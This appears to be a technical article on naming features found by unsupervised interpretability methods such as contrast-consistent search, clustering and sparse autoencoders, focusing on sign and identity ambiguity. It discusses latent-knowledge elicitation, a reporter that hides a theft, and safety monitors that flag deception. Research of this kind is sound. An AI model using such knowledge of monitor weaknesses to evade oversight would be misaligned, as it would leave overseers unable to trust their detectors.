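# Anchoring the meaning of features found by unsupervised interpretability methods

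## What unsupervised methods find and what they leave unnamed

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which properties of its input a neural network represents and what the network does with them. In supervised interpretability, a researcher picks a property, gathers examples of it, and trains a detector on them. Unsupervised methods find patterns in the network's internal numbers without starting from a chosen property, and people work out afterwards what the patterns mean.

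In a simple example, Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, took pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", ran them through language models, and subtracted the internal numbers for one sentence from those for the other. A standard calculation then gives the line along which these differences are largest. Even if this line separates true sentences from false ones almost perfectly, the calculation doesn't determine which end is true. Swapping the two sentences of a pair turns the difference $d$ into $-d$, but the calculation multiplies each difference by itself, so the sign cancels and the line stays the same. Vicidomini uses examples whose truth is known to set the sign separately, with a single bit that makes the true side positive. If that bit is wrong, the detector still splits the sentences into the same two groups but labels nearly all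 of them incorrectly.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called an activation, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. One example is the activation at the tenth layer for the full stop that ends "The Sun is a star." Vicidomini reads activations at the full stop because that token is the same in both sentences of a pair. The words "star" and "planet" come earlier, so any difference between the two activations must come from something the model computed about the earlier words and carried forward.

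A direction is an arrow in the space of activations. Projecting an activation $h$ onto a direction $w$ means multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products to get a score, $w \cdot h$. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.8, −0.6) give 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Reversing the arrow to (−0.8, 0.6) keeps it on the same line but changes the sign of every score, so this one becomes −1.8.

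Researchers look for directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) accept that models encode truth along a direction but report that the direction depends on the layer, the kind of task and the instructions in the prompt.

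A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off activations. The usual kind is linear. It projects the activation onto a direction, adds a constant, and may convert the result to a probability, so that "The Sun is a star" might score 0.97 and "The Sun is a planet" 0.04. Most probes learn from labels, the known correct answers attached to examples. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, describe one of the simplest, difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation of the examples labelled false from the average of those labelled true and uses the result as the direction. The labels determine both which property the probe reads and which way the direction points, in this case from false to true. A method without labels needs another way to determine both.

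### Finding structure without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) replaces labels with contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two texts that differ only in the answer given, one true and one false, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Writing a pair doesn't require knowing the answer, because the question is paired with both. (Writing Vicidomini's pairs does require knowing what the Sun is, although the later calculation doesn't use that knowledge.) The two texts still differ in wording as well as in truth. To remove the difference in wording, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The remaining difference ought to concern truth. Their unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), learns to give a statement and its negation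 probabilities that sum to one.

How a researcher builds the pairs affects what a method can find. Vicidomini swaps a content word instead of inserting "not", reasoning that negation has its own direction in these models. A pair made with "not" would differ in both truth and negation, so a method that looks for the largest difference could find either one.

Clustering also works without labels, by grouping activations that lie close together. Burns and colleagues apply it to contrast pairs by taking the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations for each question and dividing these differences into two groups. A thousand questions might split into groups of 520 and 480. If the split follows truth, one group contains the questions whose answer is yes, but the clustering doesn't identify which group that is.

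Both of these methods look for a single contrast. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is more ambitious: it tries to break the whole activation into parts. The background assumption is superposition, the idea that a network packs in more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, though not quite, at right angles. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to undo the packing, and it has two halves. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths,

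$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list,

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training pushes towards both a small error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and sparsity, meaning that only a few features are above zero for any one token. The simplest version minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

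The designer chooses the size of the dictionary. For one small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, He and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for 80 or 160 active at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained much larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and fewer than 300 active on an average token. Feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Training gave the feature only its number, and researchers named it afterward from the texts on which it was strongest.

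### Why anyone works without labels

Labels would avoid most of this trouble, and it usually makes sense to use good ones where they exist. The case for unsupervised methods starts with questions that people can't answer reliably. Mallen and colleagues place their work in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that have more knowledge than their supervisors. If experts can't tell whether a model's claim is true, they can't label it, and a probe trained only on easy questions may not generalize to hard ones.

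Labels may also teach the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A component called a "reporter" is trained on human answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training could produce a direct translator, which turns what the AI has worked out into an answer. It could equally produce a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters agree wherever people judge correctly, so correct labels cannot distinguish them. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. When the labels contain mistakes, the simulator reproduces them and therefore fits the data better than the translator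 does.

This is a good argument against trusting labels blindly, but it doesn't show that unsupervised methods are free of the problem. A feature for "what people would say" also gives a statement and its negation opposite values, so a search for consistency could find it just as well. An unsupervised search does avoid the built-in bias towards the human answer.

Another reason to use SAEs is exploration. A dictionary may contain properties that nobody thought to look for, whereas a supervised probe finds the property its designer had in mind. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accept exploration as a use for SAEs even where a plain supervised probe would be the proper comparison for a known target.

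### Three questions before using a feature

Anyone who wants to use a feature found by an unsupervised method needs to know which property it tracks, what each end of it means, and whether the model itself uses it.

Identity ambiguity is uncertainty about which property an axis tracks. The Sun axis might track truth, how familiar a sentence is, or what most people believe, because all of these coincide on facts about the Sun. Mallen and colleagues use the term sign ambiguity for uncertainty about which end of the axis is which. Even if the axis tracks truth exactly, its positive end may stand for "false".

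Whether the model uses a feature is separate from both. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with sentiment. A feature may predict whether a text is positive or negative, it may steer the model towards positive text when turned up, or it may be the variable the model uses to judge sentiment. Each of these claims needs its own test, and a feature can predict sentiment well without the model using it.

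A researcher can choose the right sign for an axis on familiar examples and still be wrong about what the axis measures. Suppose an axis tracks how often people repeat a sentence. On everyday facts, the true sentence is nearly always the more common one, so the axis looks like a truth axis, and a researcher will set its sign with confidence. On a popular misconception, the false sentence is the more common one, so the axis scores the false sentence as true. This looks like a sign error, but flipping the sign would make the axis wrong on every case it had gotten right.

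### The same gap in older methods

Statisticians have lived with lost signs for a long time. Principal component analysis, which goes back to Pearson and Hotelling, summarises a table of measurements by the directions along which the data vary most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, set it out as follows. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix, which records how the measurements vary together. The variance along a direction $a$ of length one is $a^{\top}Sa$, and the direction that makes this largest satisfies

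$$Sa = \lambda a,$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance itself. Put $-a$ in place of $a$ and both sides change sign, so the equation still holds. The variance is the same too. The data fix the axis and leave its direction open.

Jolliffe and Cadima's example is a set of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. The main component amounts to overall size, and their plot has large teeth on the left and small ones on the right. Another statistics program may reverse the plot, but anyone who misreads it can correct the mistake by looking at the teeth.

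Neuroscientists often have to choose a component's sign, and they have routines for it. *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently* flips the main component of a group of neurons, where necessary, so that positive means a rise in the group's average firing rate. The firing rate serves as an anchor, an outside fact that fixes what a feature means. *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* uses a similar rule, flipping any component whose entries have a negative average, so that results from different participants have matching signs. Such rules carry over poorly to language models. Firing rate is a physical quantity that all neurons share, but an increase has no common meaning across the separate numbers in an activation. Making their average positive would give a consistent sign, but no reason to think that sign is the right one.

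Independent component analysis loses more than the sign. Its textbook problem is a room with two people talking and two microphones, each of which picks up a mixture of the voices:

$$x_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2.$$

The method recovers the voices $s_1$ and $s_2$ from the recordings alone, assuming that they are statistically independent and do not follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. But the microphones pick up only the products of weights and voices. As Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) point out in *Independent Component Analysis*, one can therefore double a voice and halve its weights, or multiply both by −1, without changing the recordings. A voice of 2 with a weight of 3 contributes 6, and so does a voice of −2 with a weight of −3. The order of the voices is also undetermined. Hyvärinen and Oja call the sign ambiguity "insignificant in most applications",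 which is right for sound because a voice with an inverted waveform still sounds the same to a listener. But reversing the sign of a deception score would make liars appear honest.

SAEs have some of the same ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of the dictionary's columns is arbitrary, and that a column can be stretched if its coefficient shrinks to match. A network could therefore lower its sparsity penalty during training by halving the feature strengths and doubling the columns. To prevent this, Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its column. A column's sign can't be flipped in the same way, because the usual encoders don't let a feature's strength fall below zero.

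### Measuring a score that may run backwards

The standard measure for scores of this kind is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no cut-off.

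Here are six statements with invented scores, where "true" is the positive class.

| Statement | Label | Score | Reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star. | true | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| Cats are mammals. | true | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 22 + 59 = 237. | false | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 22 + 59 = 81. | true | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cats are reptiles. | false | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| The Sun is a planet. | false | −1.8 | 1.8 |

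Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. The statements about the star and the mammals each score higher than all three false ones, which accounts for six pairs. The correct sum scores higher than the statements about the reptiles and the planet but lower than the wrong sum. The true statement therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The last column reverses every comparison, so its AUROC is 1/9, or about 0.11.

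The same thing happens with any set of scores. Write $a$ for the AUROC, $w$ for the share of pairings that the positive example wins and $t$ for the share of ties, so that $a = w + t/2$. The share of losses is $1 - w - t$. Reversing the scores swaps wins with losses and leaves ties alone, so the new value is

$$(1 - w - t) + \tfrac{t}{2} = 1 - \left(w + \tfrac{t}{2}\right) = 1 - a.$$

A score with an AUROC of 0.5 does not rank one group above the other, and negating it leaves the AUROC at 0.5. A score with an AUROC of 0.11 ranks the groups well, but in the reverse of the order its name implies. Negating the score corrects this inversion on that set of examples and raises the AUROC to 0.89. But computing an AUROC requires labels, and without them the score and its negation look equally good.

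### The order of work

The first step in naming a feature is to work out from the method's mathematics what training leaves undetermined. The
next is to identify what the feature represents, since there is little point in deciding which end of an axis means "true" if it is the wrong axis. Logic, cluster sizes or a few anchors can then determine the sign, which needs testing in other contexts because a sign that is right for one set of texts may be wrong for another. SAE features raise both problems in their own form, and there are far too many of them to name by hand, so researchers have language models write and score the names, a practice known as auto-interpretation. Any name implies a prediction about what happens when someone adds the feature's direction to the activations or removes the feature from them, and that prediction is worth testing before anyone relies on the name. The last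 step is building a safety monitor, which scores a model's activations in use and flags cases for review. The monitor depends on all the earlier answers and needs its own check that continues after it goes into service.

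## Why probes and clusters come without a sign

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) learns to separate true answers from false ones without labels, but its training doesn't determine which side is true. This is because swapping the probe's "true" and "false" outputs has little or no effect on the loss function, which training minimizes. Clustering methods and newer versions of CCS have the same symmetry.

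### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with a list of yes-no questions. For question $i$, let $x_i^+$ be the text that answers it "Yes" and $x_i^-$ the text that answers it "No". For each text $x$, the probe takes as input $\phi(x)$, the language model's activation at the last token.

To remove the effect of the wording, Burns and colleagues then normalise the activations by subtracting the two averages,

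$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ that of all the "No" texts. This relies on the correct answer being sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". If it were always "Yes", wording and truth would coincide, and the subtraction ought to remove both. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried such one-sided training sets. Probes trained only on correct solutions to maths problems did get clearly worse. But probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as with a balanced set, or better, although the same argument predicts that they should fail.

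The probe turns a normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1, which Burns and colleagues interpret as the probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the probe's direction and $b$ is a constant. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the outputs on the two texts of a pair. Since exactly one of the texts is true, the outputs should sum to one, and the consistency loss penalises any departure from this:

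$$L_{\text{cons}} = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2.$$

A probe could bring this to zero by giving 0.5 for every text. The confidence loss penalises that solution by requiring the smaller of the two outputs to be close to zero:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

CCS adds the two losses and averages the result over all pairs. Training starts from a random $\theta$ and adjusts it in small steps. Burns and colleagues repeated this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that also requires no labels.

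To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right).$$

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this simplifies. The average is above 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is greater than $p^-$. Because $\sigma$ always increases and $b$ appears on both sides, this is the same as

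$$\theta \cdot \left(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\right) > 0.$$

The answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations and on which way $\theta$ points.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, with the cut-off shifted so that half the answers fell on each side (calibrated zero-shot prompting). A supervised probe on the same activations, which Burns and colleagues treat as a ceiling, reached 83.7%.

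### Turning the probe around

Now replace $\theta$ with $-\theta$ and $b$ with $-b$. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, every output $p$ becomes $1 - p$, and every "Yes" becomes a "No". The consistency loss becomes

$$\left((1-p^+) + (1-p^-) - 1\right)^2 = (1 - p^+ - p^-)^2,$$

which is the same as before. If the two outputs sum to exactly one, the confidence loss doesn't change either. With outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, both orientations have a loss of 0.01. One probe could answer every question correctly and its reversed twin could answer every question wrongly, with no difference in loss.

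A flip changes the loss when the outputs for a pair don't sum to one. The table gives the loss for one pair before and after a flip. Its last column uses a corrected loss from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023).

| Outputs $(p^+, p^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Original total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
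| flipped: (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| flipped: (0.1, 0.8) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| flipped: (0.8, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The original loss is lower for the flipped probe because the confidence term depends only on how close an output is to 0 and ignores how close one is to 1. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, gives a simple case of this downward bias. A probe that outputs the same number $k$ for every text has a loss of $k^2 + (2k-1)^2$, which is smallest at $k = 0.4$ rather than at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues correct the bias by taking the smallest of four numbers,

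$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\left(p^+,\; p^-,\; 1-p^+,\; 1-p^-\right)^2,$$

after which a constant probe does equally well at 0.4 and 0.6, and a flip never changes the loss.

It might seem that the uncorrected version was at least choosing a sign. It was, but not on the basis of truth. Let $m$ be the smaller output and $M$ the larger. The original loss minus the flipped loss is

$$m^2 - (1-M)^2 = (m + M - 1)(1 + m - M).$$

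The last factor is never negative, so the flip lowers the loss whenever the two outputs sum to more than one. That sum does not depend on which text is true. If the correct answer is "Yes", the flip turns a right answer into a wrong one at (0.9, 0.2) and a wrong answer into a right one at (0.2, 0.9). In both cases the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

Confident outputs are no better as a guide. On a reading-comprehension dataset, Fry and colleagues compared CCS probes on two parts of the same model, its encoder and its decoder. The encoder probe gave the more extreme probabilities but was right only 52.3% of the time, against 97.8% for the decoder probe. (Farquhar and colleagues also prove that arbitrary yes-no features can reach the lowest possible CCS loss, but this is a problem of identity rather than sign.)

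### Clustering the differences

Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that drop the probabilities and work directly with the differences $c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$. The simpler one finds the top principal component of these differences, projects each difference onto it, and splits the questions at zero. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the two sides of the split could be swapped.

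There is a good reason why such a plain method works at all. EleutherAI, a research group that developed a follow-up to CCS called VINC-S, starts from a standard identity. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

The left side is large when $A$ tends to be high where $B$ is low, which is roughly what consistency between a statement and its negation requires. The top principal component therefore shares much of the logic of CCS without an explicit consistency loss. It also shares the symmetry, because reversing the signs of both scores leaves their covariance unchanged. EleutherAI uses labelled examples to choose the sign.

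High variance is a questionable guide to what matters inside a network, since a network can stretch one direction and compensate in later layers without changing its behaviour. Burns and colleagues' other method, bimodal salience search, avoids this by looking for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{var}\{\theta \cdot c_i \mid \theta \cdot c_i < 0\} + \mathrm{var}\{\theta \cdot c_i \mid \theta \cdot c_i \geq 0\}}{\mathrm{var}\{\theta \cdot c_i\}}.$$

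If four questions have scores of −3, −2, 2 and 4, the variance is 0.25 within the negative group, 1 within the positive group and about 8.19 overall, so the loss is 1.25/8.19, or about 0.15. Reversing $\theta$ changes the scores to 3, 2, −2 and −4. This swaps the two group variances but leaves their sum, the overall variance and the loss unchanged.

Farquhar and colleagues also used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It places two centres among the differences, assigns each difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The algorithm outputs group numbers, but which group becomes number 1 depends on where the centres started, and swapping the numbers doesn't change any distance.

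In Burns and colleagues' tests, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, bimodal salience search 70.2%, and the top principal component 70.1%. The contrast pairs seem to account for most of this performance, whichever objective is used.

### CCS as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each term of the CCS loss by removing the other. On Amazon reviews, full CCS scored 93%, the confidence loss alone 94%, and the consistency loss alone 67%. The confidence term blocks the solution in which every output is 0.5, but blocking that solution by other means did not repair the consistency-only probe, so the confidence term must have another use.

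Schouten and Bloem explain that a probe can be consistent merely because the activations barely vary along its direction, so every output is close to 0.5 and every pair sums to about one. The confidence term moves the probe towards directions with more variation. They argue that the proper target is for the sum of a pair's scores to be small relative to how much the scores vary in general.

This target has an exact solution. Let the rows of $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the normalised activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts, let $X$ contain the rows of both, and let $D = X^+ - X^-$. One version of their method takes the top eigenvector of

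$$D^{\top}D - X^{\top}X.$$

Multiplying this out removes the terms that involve only one kind of text. For a direction $w$ of length one, the quantity to maximise is

$$w^{\top}\left(D^{\top}D - X^{\top}X\right)w = -2\sum_i (w \cdot x_i^+)(w \cdot x_i^-),$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ now stand for the activations themselves. A pair contributes a positive amount when its two members score on opposite sides of zero. Scores of 3 and −2 contribute 12, but so do −3 and 2. The product contains $w$ twice, so its sign cancels.

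CCS starts from random weights, so different runs can reach different solutions. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 30 runs of CCS on the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% in accuracy, while the eigenproblem gave 82%. The eigenproblem has no random start, so its axis is reproducible, but someone still has to choose which end means "true".

### Exactly one missing bit

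Vicidomini proves that labels contribute little to an axis of this kind, although finding it seems to require knowing which sentence in each pair is true. His axis is the direction $v_1$ along which his true-minus-false differences are largest. It is the top right singular vector of the matrix $D$ whose rows are those differences.

Lemma 1 of his paper states that it does not. Let $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ be the activations of the two sentences in pair $i$, in any fixed order. Let $s_i$ be +1 if someone designates sentence A as true and −1 if they designate sentence B. The difference for that pair is then

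$$d_i = s_i\,(h_i^A - h_i^B),$$

and the lemma says that the line through $v_1$ is the same for every choice of the $s_i$. The proof takes one step. The right singular vectors of $D$ are the eigenvectors of $D^{\top}D$, and

$$D^{\top}D = \sum_i d_i d_i^{\top} = \sum_i s_i^2\,(h_i^A - h_i^B)(h_i^A - h_i^B)^{\top}.$$

Since $s_i^2 = 1$ in either case, the labels vanish.

For example, take two pairs with differences (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then

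$$D^{\top}D = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the top eigenvector lies along (1, 1). Mislabelling the second pair changes its difference to (−1, −2), but the products of its entries are still 1, 2 and 4, so the matrix and the axis stay the same.

The lemma requires the raw differences. Ordinary principal component analysis first subtracts their average, which depends on the labels. With the correct labels, the average is (1.5, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The top axis then lies along (1, −1), at right angles to the one above. If all the differences run from false to true, centring them removes the direction they share. Burns and colleagues avoid this because their differences always run from "No" to "Yes", whichever answer is correct.

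Vicidomini's hand-picked set has 45 pairs, which someone could label in $2^{45}$ ways, or about 35 trillion. All of them produce the same axis. Once the axis is there, it ranks one sentence above the other in every pair, and reversing it reverses all 45 rankings together. Only two of the 35 trillion labellings fit the axis exactly, and they are opposites of each other. If the axis does track truth, a single bit chooses between them. (One bit may not be enough for every kind of sentence, as Vicidomini's own results with negation show.)

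A "label-free" method can estimate its axis without labels and still depend on human knowledge before and after that step. Whoever writes the sentence pairs has to know the facts, so writing them is a form of supervision. Estimating the axis then uses only the fact that the two sentences in each pair differ in truth. Deciding which end of the axis means "true" takes one bit of supervision for the whole axis, and measuring how well the axis works also requires labels.

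Vicidomini fixes the bit on training pairs and measures the AUROC on other pairs, so a wrong sign would show up as a value below 0.5. For one small model the AUROC was 0.938. He also repeated the whole procedure 200 times with random labels within each pair, which by the lemma spoils only the orientation and the scoring. The average was 0.588 rather than 0.5 because the procedure reports the best layer out of 29, and the best of many noisy results is usually above chance.

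### How the scoring hid the problem

Choosing the better of two orientations has a similar effect. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the CCS loss doesn't specify which predictions mean "Yes". They outline a way to find out from logical combinations of statements, but in their experiments they compare the predictions with the test labels, compute the accuracy both ways round, and report the higher figure. If $a$ is the accuracy in one orientation, the reported score is

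$$\max(a, 1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

This score can never fall below 50%, and it is the same for a probe that is right 84% of the time as for one that is wrong 84% of the time.

Pure guessing gets a small bonus. Burns and colleagues usually tested on 400 items, 40% of the 1,000 that they drew from each dataset. A probe that guesses gets 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 10$ items, or 2.5 percentage points. For a distribution close to normal, the average distance from the mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations. The average reported accuracy is therefore

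$$50\% + 0.80 \times 2.5\% \approx 52\%.$$

With 100 test items instead of 400, it would be about 54%.

The effect is much larger for directions that carry some information. A direction picked at random is as likely to be $\theta$ as $-\theta$. If one is right 70% of the time, the other is right 30%, so with a fixed sign they average 50%. Under the better-of-two rule, both score 70%. Roger describes this as extracting one bit of information from the test labels. He found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets. In Fry and colleagues' broader comparison, random probes averaged 63.9%, CCS 71.1% and the top principal component 73.1%. The right baseline for CCS is therefore well above 50%, and training added about seven points in that comparison. Someone from the CCS side objected in a reply to Roger's post that the gain can still be large, since going from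 75% to 95% on an easy dataset removes four-fifths of the errors.

For the question that Burns and colleagues were asking, whether activations contain a readable split between true and false answers, the rule is defensible. But it doesn't measure how a detector would perform without labels. If a coin toss decides the sign, a probe with a reported accuracy of 71.2% has an expected accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 71.2\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 28.8\% = 50\%.$$

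The rule also applies to each test set separately. Burns and colleagues report that CCS trained on Amazon reviews averages 71.8% accuracy on other datasets, and they take this to suggest that models represent truth in a similar way across tasks. The result does suggest that the split carries over, but a probe whose sign was correct on film reviews and reversed on news topics would score just as well as one whose sign was correct on both. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues guarded against this by setting the sign on one group of topics and keeping it for another, because choosing it again could have hidden systematic errors.

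When Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and principal components on Llama 3.1 models in 2026, they still chose whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. They warn that without labels to check against, an unsupervised method that doesn't work could go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically. There would be no labels, for example, if someone used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice.

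## Checking which feature has been found

CCS and the clustering methods tend to find whichever feature varies most in the activations, among those that take opposite values for a statement and its negation. That feature is only sometimes truth. CCS was expected to find truth because few other features of a text seemed to behave this way, but later work showed that a great many do.

### The argument that a few bits are enough

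Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, argued optimistically in 2022 that a language model might separately represent whether a sentence is true and whether a person would call it true, since both help it predict text. Representing "Bill Gates would call this true" would help it little unless the prompt mentioned Gates. A search for consistent features should therefore find only a few candidates. Researchers could find one, look for another that is uncorrelated with it, and repeat this until none were left.

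Choosing among the candidates would then take very little information. Each bit halves the list, so three bits pick one candidate out of eight and ten bits pick one out of 1,024. Burns expected that one to three bits would remain and thought that researchers could supply them without labels. On questions that only a superhuman model can answer, for example, a feature for human opinion should stay near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should be confident. (He was more cautious about the models of the time, which he thought might have only the human feature.)

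This argument can fail if consistency does not exclude features unrelated to truth, or if there are too many truth-like features to list.

### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss excludes almost nothing. Take any yes-no property of the questions and write $h(q_i) = 1$ if question $i$ has it and 0 if not. The property could be whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss. Their Theorem 1 is that some probe has the lowest possible loss and answers every question according to $h$. The probe is

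$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

Substituting these outputs into the two parts of the loss gives

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left(h(q_i) + 1 - h(q_i) - 1\right)^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\left(h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\right)^2 = 0,$$

where the second is zero because either $h(q_i)$ or $1 - h(q_i)$ is always 0. The probe's final answer is the average $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(h(q_i) + 1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right) = h(q_i)$, as the theorem requires. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-no questions, and all 16 have a loss of zero. With 1,000 questions, the loss on its own leaves 1,000 bits open rather than three.

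Theorem 2 covers real probes, whose loss never reaches exactly zero. As the previous section showed, reversing a probe's outputs on every question leaves the corrected loss unchanged. Because that loss is a sum with one term per question, reversing the outputs on only some questions also leaves it unchanged. The table shows a probe that answers four questions correctly, then the same probe with its outputs reversed on the middle two.

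| Question | Outputs $(p^+, p^-)$ | Answer | New outputs | New answer | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | (0.9, 0.2) | Yes | (0.9, 0.2) | Yes | 0.02 |
| Are cats reptiles? | (0.1, 0.7) | No | (0.9, 0.3) | Yes | 0.05 |
| Is the Sun a star? | (0.8, 0.1) | Yes | (0.2, 0.9) | No | 0.02 |
| Is the Sun a planet? | (0.2, 0.9) | No | (0.2, 0.9) | No | 0.02 |

The new probe has the same loss but detects questions about cats. Choosing which questions to reverse can turn any probe into a detector of any yes-no property without changing its loss.

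Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs show only that such probes exist. Training may never find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express them. A linear probe uses one direction for all questions, so it can detect cats only if that direction separates questions about cats from the rest. The theorems show that a low loss doesn't guarantee that the probe has found truth. What CCS finds in practice depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and has to be determined by experiment.

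### Random words in film reviews

The first experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews from IMDb. Each contrast pair consisted of two copies of a review, one followed by a sentence calling its sentiment positive and the other by a sentence calling it negative. Farquhar and colleagues added a word to the end of both texts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

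The unsupervised methods recovered the sentiment well without the random word, but adding it reduced their accuracy on sentiment to chance (50%). Principal components and k-means sorted the reviews by the random word instead. Many of the CCS probes did the same, some with 100% accuracy, although they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights.

This is puzzling at first, because these methods use the contrast between the two texts of a pair, and both texts end in the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose the model has a direction for the combination of the sentiment label and the last word, with a value of +1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. In a "Banana" pair, the "positive" text has +1 and the "negative"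 text −1, and in a "Shed" pair the values are swapped. This feature therefore takes opposite values within every pair, but its average over all the "positive" texts is zero, so normalisation doesn't remove it.

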